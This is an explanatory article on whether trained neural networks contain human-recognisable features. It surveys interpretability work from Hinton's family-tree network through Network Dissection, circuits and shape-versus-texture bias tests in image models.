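# Do trained neural networks contain the features their designers hoped for? What interpretability research has found

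## What designers hoped to find inside a trained network

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights. It starts with random values and adjusts them gradually until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the correct ones. Image recognition, machine translation and chatbots all use networks trained this way. Training produces weights that work, but no explanation of how they work. Interpretability researchers try to find out what the parts of such a network do.

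Since the 1980s, many people who built neural networks have hoped that training would produce internal parts a person could recognise and name. For example, a network that sorts photographs would contain an edge detector and a wheel detector, and one that stores facts about a family would contain a unit for a person's nationality. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), mostly researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describe the most literal version of this ideal, an image classifier in which every unit fires for only one visual feature, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. They say this would be convenient if true, and explain why it often isn't.

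### Neurons, layers and directions

The smallest working part of a network is a neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The output is the neuron's activation. When LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) reviewed deep learning, the most popular function was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and in the simplest networks each layer takes its input from the activations of the layer below. The layers between input and output are called "hidden" because the training examples specify the network's inputs and desired outputs but not what happens in between.

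One of the smallest possible edge detectors takes its input from a camera with two pixels, whose brightnesses are L and R. One hidden neuron computes n1 = ReLU(L − R), the other computes n2 = ReLU(R − L), and an output neuron adds the two. If L is 0.9 and R is 0.2, then n1 is 0.7, n2 is 0 and the output is 0.7. If the pixels are swapped, n2 becomes the active neuron and the output is still 0.7. If the pixels are equally bright, all three neurons output 0. The hidden neurons are easy to interpret, since n1 means "brighter on the left" and n2 means "brighter on the right".

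The two activations can also be plotted as a point, with n1 on one axis and n2 on the other. A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's neurons, read as a single quantity. Here the direction n1 + n2 gives the contrast between the pixels, and the direction n1 − n2 gives the signed difference L − R. A single neuron is also a direction, with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on all the others. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as contrast, and it can have its own direction without having its own neuron.

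These weights were easy to read because a person wrote them with a purpose in mind. In practice, weights come from a training procedure like the one Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. It measures the error E, the squared gap between actual and desired outputs. Working backwards from the output layer, it calculates how a small change in each weight w would change E, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error: Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, where ε sets the step size. The training examples specify only inputs and desired outputs, so the procedure has to determine when each hidden neuron should be active, which Rumelhart and his co-authors wrote "amounts to deciding what these units should represent."

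### The forms the hope took

In *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, a survey of the early learning methods, Hinton set out the aim that internal units should come to represent important features of the task. This seemed to happen in an early case, the family-tree network from *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986). Hinton drew up two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people in three generations. The trees yield 104 facts of the form person, relationship, person. For example, given "Colin" and "has-aunt", the network has to switch on the outputs for both of Colin's aunts.

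The input has one unit for each of the 24 people, so it doesn't represent Colin as more similar to his sister than to an unrelated Italian. These 24 units feed six hidden neurons, and the units for the twelve relationships feed another six. Both groups feed a central layer of twelve neurons, followed by a layer of six and then the 24 possible answers. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, the network answered all 100 correctly.

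Hinton then looked at the weights running into the six person neurons. Neuron 1 mostly separated the English from the Italians. Neuron 2 tracked generation, with a middling activation for the middle generation, and neuron 6 tracked the branch of the family. None of these features was in the input. They were useful because nationality was on one neuron and most of the others didn't depend on it, so each English person had nearly the same pattern as his or her Italian counterpart, and one set of rules could serve both trees. When tested on the four facts left out of training, the network got all four right in one run and three in a second run that started from different random weights.

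None of the six neurons encoded a person's sex, which Hinton admitted was surprising at first. He reasoned that every relationship in the list (father, aunt, nephew and so on) already fixes the sex of the answer, so the sex of the first person adds nothing. One of the six relationship neurons only predicted the sex of the second person. Had the list included "spouse", he thought, training would have favoured a neuron for the first person's sex more strongly. A designer who had listed the obvious features in advance would have found nationality, generation and branch, but not sex.

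The result is charming, but it is weak evidence. Rumelhart and colleagues, who reported the same network, say they shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent after each update to make the weights easier to interpret, so the weights are readable partly by design. The interpretations come from inspecting the weights, and neither paper reports switching off neuron 1 to see whether the network then confused the two nationalities.

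*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes an idea that in one sense rivals the hope for readable neurons. It distinguishes local representations, which give each entity its own unit, from distributed ones, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in the patterns of many entities. Distributed representations generalise without any extra mechanism. If chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will also raise its estimate that gorillas do, because the weights it changes also act on the gorilla pattern.

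Hinton and colleagues show why a distributed scheme can also be more exact. Suppose each of n neurons covers a zone of radius r in a space of k dimensions, and the zones overlap. As a feature moves along a straight line through the space, the set of active neurons changes whenever the line crosses the border of a zone. The number of crossings grows with the number of zone centres within distance r of the line, so accuracy is proportional to n × r^(k−1). For a feature with six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate, although each neuron alone becomes less precise. This works only if few features are present at once; otherwise their patterns become hard to tell apart. It is therefore not very useful to ask what a single neuron means in a network like this. Hinton and colleagues also warn that a person who has wired up a network by hand may feel that he understands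 it, but "this understanding can often be illusory", because the network's behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences.

The same network can use both schemes, depending on what it represents. In the family-tree network, a person is a distributed pattern over six neurons, while nationality is mostly local to one neuron. The vocabulary never quite settled. *Distributed Representation* (1989), a University of Pittsburgh dissertation, complained that nobody had given the term a general and systematic definition. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, uses "composition" for the readable arrangement, in which independent features such as "green" and "square" each have a neuron or a direction, and a green square is the two together. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, uses "Local Representation" hypothesis for the idea that single neurons correspond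 to variables a person can interpret.

The best-known form of the hope concerns images. For decades, engineers had designed by hand the programs that turned pixels into useful features. In their review, LeCun and colleagues explain that deep learning replaces this work with layers of features learned from data. The first layer typically detects edges at particular places and angles. The second typically detects motifs, which are arrangements of edges. A third may combine motifs into parts of familiar objects, and later layers would detect whole objects. The words "typically" and "may" come from the review, but readers who repeat the account tend to drop them. LeCun and colleagues support the account mainly by observing that images consist of objects made of parts made of edges, much as speech consists of words made of syllables made of sounds. This structure makes it plausible that a network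 would have a matching set of neurons, but it doesn't show that training produces one.

For words, LeCun and colleagues make a similar claim and trace it to the family-tree work. A network that predicts the next word turns each word into a list of numbers, and they say one can interpret each active number as a separate feature of the word. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) later claim less in *Deep Learning for AI*. They keep the principle that features in one layer combine into more abstract features in the next, but they represent a concept as a whole vector of activity. In all these accounts, the features are a by-product of training on a task, although some researchers have since tried to train networks to contain chosen features.

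### Five separate claims

Taken together, these accounts promise several things at once, and any of them could hold while another fails:

1. Each neuron has one meaning.
2. The meanings are ones that people already have.
3. The network uses them to produce its output.
4. A researcher could complete the list of them.
5. Another training run would yield the same list.

A failure of the second claim is easily mistaken for a failure of the first. Hinton suggested avoiding arguments about whether a network really understands what "old" means by treating a neuron as a division of the people into those who activate it and those who do not. There are more than eight million ways to divide 24 people into two groups, and English has names for very few of them. A neuron might match one of the unnamed divisions exactly, and that division might be just what the task requires. An observer who compared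 the neuron with a list of familiar properties would see a bit of nationality and a bit of age, and would probably call it polysemantic, the usual word for a neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

A network's activations can contain information about a property that the network doesn't use. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a named property from those activations. Olah considers a network with one neuron for every pairing of shape and colour, such as red circle, red square and blue circle. A probe for "red" would succeed here, since it need only add up the neurons for red things, but he does not think this network should count as having a feature for red. To show that a network uses a feature, a researcher has to intervene, either by removing a neuron or direction (ablation) or by adding a direction to the activations (steering), and check whether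 the output changes as expected from the feature's supposed meaning.

Hinton named the roles of only three of the six person neurons in the family-tree network, so his account of it is incomplete. Those three are enough to show that some features are recognisable, but not that the network lacks a particular feature, because that feature could be in the other three neurons.

The fifth claim had the least support. Hinton trained the network twice, but he compared the two runs by their scores on the four held-out facts, not neuron by neuron. LeCun and colleagues report that large networks nearly always reach solutions of very similar quality whatever their starting weights, but this finding concerns only quality. Two networks can give the same answers and still divide up the people differently. It doesn't matter if the order changes, so nationality may be on neuron 1 in one run and on neuron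 4 in the next. But if the features themselves differ, a neuron's name describes one training run and we learn little about the task from it.

### Mixed neurons without overlap

Even the first claim needs care, because a neuron can respond to several features although the network stores them perfectly separately. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores two independent features, a and b, along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. When a is 1 and b is 0, the activations are (0.71, 0.71). When b is 1 and a is 0, they are (0.71, −0.71). In general, n1 = 0.71a + 0.71b and n2 = 0.71a − 0.71b. Here 0.71 is 1/√2 rounded, and the 1.41 in the table is √2 rounded.

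| a | b | n1 | n2 | (n1 + n2)/1.41 | (n1 − n2)/1.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 3 | 1 |

Someone who studies n1 alone finds that it responds equally to a and b, and concludes that it is polysemantic. The same is true of n2, apart from the sign. But the last two columns recover both features exactly, whatever their values, because there are as many neurons as features and the directions for a and b are at right angles, so neither feature affects the reading of the other. The neurons look polysemantic only because the observer picked the wrong axes. Olah considers such a code distributed in a trivial sense, since it is a rotated version of one that nobody would call distributed.

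The example needs neurons whose outputs can go negative. A ReLU would cut the −0.71 to 0, so b alone would give (0.71, 0), and the formula for a would return 0.5 where the true value is 0. Elhage and colleagues explain the general point with the idea of a privileged basis. In some layers, such as the lists of numbers that stand for words, one can apply an invertible linear transformation to the activations and undo it in the next set of weights without changing the network's behavior. There is no reason to expect features to line up with individual units in these layers, and Elhage and colleagues prefer not to call such units neurons. A function like ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes the axes special, or "privileged". This may encourage features to line up with the axes, but it does not guarantee it.

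In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. If the two neurons above also store a third feature, c, along the direction (1, 0), then c alone produces the activations (1, 0), and the formula for a returns 0.71 although a is absent. No other direction for c would avoid such errors, because no third direction on the plane is at right angles to both of the others. The theory of superposition addresses why a network might store features this way despite the errors. In both a rotated code and superposition, a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. The rotated code becomes readable once someone finds the right axes, but no choice of axes can give each of three features its own axis when there are only two neurons.

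## What single neurons in image networks respond to

Researchers commonly use two methods to find out what a neuron in an image network responds to. One is to run a large collection of pictures through the network and look at those that activate the neuron most. If most of them contain lamps, the neuron may be a lamp detector. The other is feature visualisation, which starts from a random image and changes its pixels until the neuron responds strongly.

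Most of the networks below are convolutional. In a convolutional layer, each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image and produces a grid of activations, so a wheel detector would have a high activation wherever there is a wheel. Researchers also call such a neuron a unit, a filter or a channel.

### How feature visualisation works

Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights. Feature visualisation holds the weights fixed and changes the image. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method under the name "activation maximization". In its usual modern form, the aim is to find the image x* for which the expression in brackets is largest:

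x* = arg max [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

Here x is the list of pixel values, a(x) is the neuron's activation, R(x) is a penalty that is large when the image looks unnatural, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The steps are:

1. Fill the image with random pixel values.
2. Calculate how a small change in each pixel would change a(x) − λR(x), with the same backward calculation as in training.
3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the total.
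4. Repeat until the total stops rising.

In the two-pixel camera from the previous section, the first neuron computes ReLU(L − R). If the search starts at L = 0.5 and R = 0.4, the activation is 0.1. Raising L or lowering R increases the activation, so a step of 0.1 leads to L = 0.6 and R = 0.3, where the activation is 0.3. Every further step adds 0.2, so the search never ends without a limit. Erhan and colleagues set the limit by rescaling the image to a fixed overall size after each step. If L² + R² has to equal 1, the search stops at (0.71, −0.71), which is bright on the left and dark on the right. This is a picture of the neuron's weights, 1 and −1, as it always is for a neuron in the first layer. The method becomes useful in deeper layers, where nobody can view the weights as an image.

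In a deep network, the raw result is mostly noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe images full of fine, meaningless patterns that don't occur in real life but still excite the neuron. They say they don't fully understand why these patterns form. One important cause seems to be that many layers skip positions or merge neighbouring ones. The calculation in step 2 then gives some pixels more influence than the pixels next to them, in a checkerboard pattern, and each update adds a little more of this pattern to the image. Training doesn't prevent this, because it only shapes the network's responses to photographs.

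The penalty discourages such patterns. A simple version adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. In a row of four pixels, the alternating pattern 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total difference of 3, while the clean edge 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total of only 1. Because the edge is still penalised, this method suppresses some real detail along with the noise. Researchers can also shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns which survive small movements can build up. A third method is to search only among images produced by a second network that has learned to generate realistic pictures. This gives the most photographic results, but makes it unclear which parts of the picture come from the neuron and which from the second network. The images therefore depend partly on the researcher's choices, and later experiments with human judges showed that they can be misleading.

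Unlike a collection of top pictures, feature visualisation can separate what excites a neuron from what merely tends to appear beside it, but it normally yields only one extreme example. For one neuron in GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert first obtained an image with eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. They then searched for several images at once, favouring images that differed from each other. Some of these had no eyes, but they shared the texture of fur. The neuron's top photographs were consistent with this, including one of a spoon that looked a bit like dog fur.

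### Faces, dogs and lamps

Erhan and colleagues tried the method on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on tiny patches of natural photographs. They ran the search from nine random starting images for each neuron, and most runs ended in roughly the same pattern, even in the third layer. This surprised them because a neuron in that layer could easily have had many separate peaks in its activation. They also fed each neuron's preferred pattern to the other neurons and found that the patterns were mostly specific to one neuron.

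However, a neuron whose activation has a single peak doesn't necessarily represent a single concept. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) found neurons in the late layers of a photograph classifier that responded most strongly to hybrids of unrelated things. For one neuron, the search for the image that activated it most produced a mixture of a yellow dog and a bathtub, regardless of where the search started.

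The best-known early success came from Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. They trained a network with a billion connections to reproduce unlabelled images, using one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. They then tested every neuron as a face detector on 37,000 images, 13,026 of them faces, trying 20 cut-offs for each neuron. The best neuron classified 81.7 per cent of the images correctly. Answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8 per cent, and the best neuron in the untrained network scored 67 per cent. Other neurons scored about 75 per cent on cat faces and about 77 per cent on human bodies.

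The face neuron is a real finding, but it was not a very good face detector. It misclassified about 6,800 images, and the best of 100,000 simple filters, which were patches cut from the training images, reached 74 per cent accuracy. The most convincing evidence is that the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5 per cent when Le and colleagues removed images with faces from the training set, so the network had learned about faces from seeing them and not from a general property of its design.

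In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) traced a neuron's activation back to the parts of a photograph that had caused it. They reported that neurons in the second layer of a classifier responded to corners, those in the third to textures, and those in the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs. This is close to the sequence of edges, motifs and parts that LeCun and colleagues later described.

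It is hard to predict which features a network trained on objects should contain. People divide a face into parts they have words for, such as the nose and mouth, but a different division might be more useful for the network's task. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, therefore studied a network trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. Scenes consist of objects with familiar names, so the expected features were clear, although the training images were labelled only by scene.

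Paid raters looked at the 60 image regions that excited each neuron most, named their common theme and marked the regions that did not fit. In each layer, around 60 per cent of neurons had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their regions. In the last convolutional layer, 141 of the 256 neurons seemed to detect objects. Fifteen detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, each a different type.

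The number of neurons for an object correlated strongly (0.84) with how often that object was the most useful one for telling scenes apart, but only moderately (0.54) with how often it appeared in a separate set of labelled scenes. This fits Hinton's family-tree network, which learned to represent nationality and generation because they helped with its task. The remaining 115 neurons did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues could not rule out that the network also relied on textures or parts.

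### Network Dissection

Raters are slow, and they can usually find some theme if they look for one. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced them with a fixed list of concepts and a score. They merged several collections of labelled photographs into a set called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, from eleven colours to hundreds of kinds of object. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have more than one. For example, a black pixel on a cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The procedure for each neuron is:

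1. Run every image through the network and record the neuron's activation at each position.
2. Choose a cut-off that only 0.5 per cent of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge the grid of activations to the size of the image, and mark the pixels above the cut-off.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled by the number that are marked, labelled or both. This is the intersection over union, or IoU.
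5. Give the neuron the concept with the highest IoU, and count it as a detector if the IoU is above 0.04.

If a neuron marks 500 pixels, lamps cover 1,000 and 300 are in both regions, the IoU is 300/1,200, or 0.25. The threshold of 0.04 is much more lenient, since two regions of equal size reach it when about 8 per cent of each overlaps the other. This is still well above chance, because two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5 per cent of all pixels would score about 0.0025. Bau and colleagues say that a different threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

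They checked the automatic labels against human descriptions for AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers, in a version trained on scenes. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the same work, break the results down by type:

| Layer | Neurons | Neurons people could describe | Colour | Texture | Object part | Object | Automatic label accepted by raters |
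|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 (59%) | 36 | 19 | 0 | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 (49%) | 45 | 53 | 0 | 22 | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 (64%) | 44 | 64 | 13 | 109 | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 (67%) | 19 | 72 | 17 | 127 | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 (76%) | 12 | 23 | 16 | 114 | 71% |

The last column covers only the neurons that people could describe, and materials and scenes are omitted here. Designers expected the shift from colours and textures to objects, but parts don't dominate in any layer. The first layer's figure is low partly because Broden's colours and textures fit only a minority of the neurons there. A neuron with a clear meaning scores poorly if its concept is missing from Broden's list.

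A larger scene network, VGG-16, has 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) matched them to 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, they found only 28 kinds of object but 25 parts. These figures count distinct concepts, and several neurons often share one.

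Network Dissection also touches on whether another training run would yield the same features. Bau and colleagues retrained AlexNet three times from different random weights and got similar numbers of detectors each time. This is encouraging, but the detectors could still respond to different concepts in each run.

### Random directions

Before Network Dissection, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gave good reason to doubt that single neurons were special. Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most activated single neurons and those that most activated random directions in the same layer. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a rounded lower stroke. The top images for a random direction were just as coherent, and the same was true of photographs in AlexNet. They concluded that the meaning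 lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual neurons.

Bau and colleagues tested this by multiplying the activations of the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer by a random rotation matrix. As in the 45-degree code from the previous section, each new axis is a mixture of the old neurons and no information is lost. But the number of distinct concepts with a matching axis fell by 80 per cent, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other versions of AlexNet, and the number fell in both. They also retrained the upper layers, reaching 51.7 per cent accuracy with rotated activations and 51.9 per cent with unrotated ones. The alignment between neurons and concepts therefore comes from training, although a network can do the task about as well without that alignment.

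Both results can be true, since they measure different things. Szegedy and colleagues judged a handful of top images by eye and gave no score. Suppose one neuron responds only to dogs and another only to cars, both with activations from 0 to 10, and no image contains both. A mixed direction, 0.8 × dog + 0.6 × car, has a value of 8 for the strongest dog image and 6 for the strongest car image. Every image with a value above 6 is of a dog, so anyone who looks only at the top of the list will think the direction detects only dogs, even though cars appear further down.

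Network Dissection includes activations much further down the list. With a 13 × 13 grid for each of some 60,000 images, the top 0.5 per cent is around 50,000 positions. Zhou and colleagues report a case that fits this explanation. After the rotation, the top images for one mixed direction consistently showed heads, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single neuron for heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also reported experience consistent with both papers: random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do. The 80 per cent drop is also consistent with this, because a fifth as many concepts still had a match after the rotation.

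The results for random directions suggest that coherent top images are not enough to show that a neuron has a particular meaning, which weakens all the earlier findings based only on top images.

### From neurons to circuits

None of this shows that the network uses its lamp and snow detectors. Bau, Zhu and colleagues tested this in VGG-16 by forcing neurons to output zero and measuring how well the network could still tell ski resorts from other scenes, a task on which guessing scores 50 per cent. The four neurons whose removal did the most damage detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them lowered the score from 81.4 to 64 per cent. Removing the 20 most important neurons lowered it to 53.5 per cent, but accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene hardly changed. With those 20 neurons on and the other 492 off, the score for ski resorts was still 77.7 per cent.

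This is much better evidence than a row of pictures. The researchers chose the four neurons by how much removing them hurt recognition, not by their labels, so it is informative that the labels fit a ski resort. A harder test would be to predict from a neuron's label which scenes the network will recognize less well without it. Neurons that mattered to many kinds of scene also matched concepts more closely than neurons that mattered to one or none, so the neurons that are easy to label may not be typical of the layer.

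The year after *Feature Visualization*, Google's researchers noted a similar gap in their own work. They wrote in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that their pictures had not shown how the neurons connect to what the network does. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *Zoom In* by reading the weights between neurons in GoogLeNet. They called a group of features and the weights that join them a "circuit".

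The example they studied most carefully is a family of curve detectors, neurons in an early layer that each respond to curved lines at a particular angle. In a follow-up, *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata and colleagues drew artificial curves and rotated them gradually. Each neuron responded most strongly near its own angle and less as the curve rotated away from it. For *Curve Circuits* (2021), they wrote the weights for a set of curve detectors by hand, based on their account of how the trained ones worked. The handmade neurons behaved similarly, which would have been unlikely if the account were vague or mistaken.

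*Zoom In* also describes a car detector that takes its input from neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels. Its weights are positive for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, and negative for the reverse. An engineer might have designed it the same way. In the next layer, however, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) reports more abstract neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with their captions. One neuron responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. It has a single meaning only if "things to do with spiders" counts as one. Responding to writing can also make CLIP misclassify images. When the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified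 the apple as an iPod.

### Missed objects and weak activations

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) objected to the term "object detector". A detector should respond to most examples of its object and to little else, and the images that activate a neuron most strongly can't establish either. Gale and colleagues recorded the responses of over 5,000 AlexNet neurons to 721,536 photographs from 1,000 classes, about 720 per class. Even if a neuron's top 60 images all belonged to one class, they would make up only about 8 per cent of that class.

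Gale and colleagues instead looked for the class and cut-off that gave each neuron the highest value of

informedness = hit rate + correct-rejection rate − 1

where the hit rate is the share of the class above the cut-off, and the correct-rejection rate is the share of all other images below it. Even the most selective neurons missed many members of their class, responded to many other images, or both. The same was true of neurons in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that earlier papers had presented as object detectors.

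Any one object is rare, so false alarms can outnumber correct detections. At a suitable cut-off, the best airplane neuron in the VGG-16 study separated two classes of airplane from the other classes in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates above, was 85.6 per cent. If both rates are 85.6 per cent and all classes are equally large, only about one in 85 of the images above the cut-off shows an airplane. A higher cut-off would give a purer set but miss more airplanes.

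However, a low hit rate doesn't prove that a neuron has more than one meaning. The six lamp neurons that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues found each responded most strongly to a different type of lamp, so each would miss most lamps even if it had only one meaning. Gale and colleagues have a good case against the claim that these neurons detect whole classes of object, but a weaker one against the claim that each neuron has one meaning.

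Published examples also make it hard to tell how common clear neurons are. To their credit, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published an image for every channel in GoogLeNet, including awkward cases such as a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars. But one image per neuron shows only its strongest response. Network Dissection covers many more images but excludes 99.5 per cent of each neuron's activations. Some of these are zero and some may be noise, but others could carry information about a second feature, and the next layer receives all of them.

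## Controlled tests of image features

A researcher can study which features a network uses without looking at its neurons, by changing an image and checking whether the network's answer changes. People can take the same test, so their answers can be compared with the network's. Shape is the obvious feature to test first. If a network combines edges into motifs, motifs into parts and parts into objects, as LeCun and colleagues described, it should recognise a cat mainly by the arrangement of its contours.

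### A cat with the skin of an elephant

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) compared how people and four convolutional neural networks (CNNs) classify images in which shape and texture disagree. The researchers took 160 photographs of objects and 48 photographs of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles, from 16 categories. They used an algorithm called style transfer to redraw the objects with the textures, producing 1,280 images, including a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and clicked on one of the 16 categories.

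The score, called shape bias, is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

For the elephant-skinned cat, "cat" is a shape answer and "elephant" is a texture answer, and all other answers are ignored. Shape bias is the percentage of the remaining answers that match the shape. It was 95.9 per cent for people, 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 per cent for GoogLeNet, 17.2 per cent for VGG-16 and 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50, a deeper network. GoogLeNet also has the car detector that combines windows, car bodies and wheels, so a network can evidently contain a circuit for an object's shape and still go by texture when the two conflict.

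The training task seems to be a large part of the reason. Geirhos and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with a modified version that could only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels, which are too small to show the shape of most objects. The modified network still had the correct class among its top five answers for 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs, against 92.9 per cent for the normal network. Training therefore puts limited pressure on a network to develop detectors for whole shapes. When they gave every training photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class, the patch network reached only 10 per cent. A normal ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images reached a shape bias of 81 per cent. Hinton's family-tree network similarly didn't encode the first person's sex, which its task made redundant.

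### Newer models

Several kinds of model now score much higher. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested models that answer questions about images, including GPT-4V. Most preferred shape, though less strongly than people do, and changing only the prompt could move the score between 49 and 72 per cent. Image generators come closer to people. In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023), Stable Diffusion scored 93 per cent and Google's Imagen 99 per cent when used as classifiers.

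Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, got a similar result from an ordinary ResNet-50. Its training images were at first blurred, low in contrast and almost grey, and gradually became clearer, following measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25. Contrast mattered more than blur. A version trained with only the changes in contrast scored 73 per cent, while one trained with only the changes in blur scored 41 per cent.

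However, a high shape bias score doesn't require new features. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, noticed that Imagen shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine texture. They blurred the test images for a large open version of CLIP and changed nothing else. Its shape bias rose from 60 to 96 per cent, the human average.

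| Observer | Shape bias | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 22% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, repainted training images | 81% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| Models that answer questions about images | 53–74% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, gradually clearer images | 90% | Lu and colleagues |
| ViT-22B, a very large classifier | 87% | Wolff and colleagues |
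| Open version of CLIP | 60% | Wolff and colleagues |
| The same model, blurred test images | 96% | Wolff and colleagues |
| Imagen | 99% | Wolff and colleagues |

The two CLIP rows use the same weights. Shape bias therefore depends on the information in the image as well as on what the network has learned, and either may explain a difference between two models.

### Objections to the cue-conflict test

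Style transfer applies the texture to the background as well as the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50's preference for texture grew steadily as the experimenters faded the background from white to textured. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds that the textures contain pieces of shape. It also notes that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

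Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to name the shape or texture in such images. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kim and colleagues also object to measuring shape bias as a ratio, because a model that identifies 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80 and 20 per cent, although the second is far better at both.

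How strongly networks appear to favour texture over shape also depends heavily on the list of permitted answers. When convolutional networks could choose from all the ImageNet classes, they matched the shape in 4 per cent of the images and the texture in 21 per cent. With a restricted list, they matched the shape in 20 per cent and the texture in 30 per cent. These averages imply shape biases of 16 and 40 per cent respectively.

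### Removing one feature at a time

The cue a network favours when cues conflict may not be the one it needs to classify an ordinary photograph. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as ears and wheels. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to grey. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

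| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that these networks rely mainly on local shape, which is closer to the part detectors that designers expected. But networks trained on satellite and aerial photographs depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images depended more on colour.

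The comparison has a weakness, though. Shuffling 36 pieces may simply destroy more of the image than smoothing it does. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described every image with a fixed set of measurements, independent of the networks under test, and calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is

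damage = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

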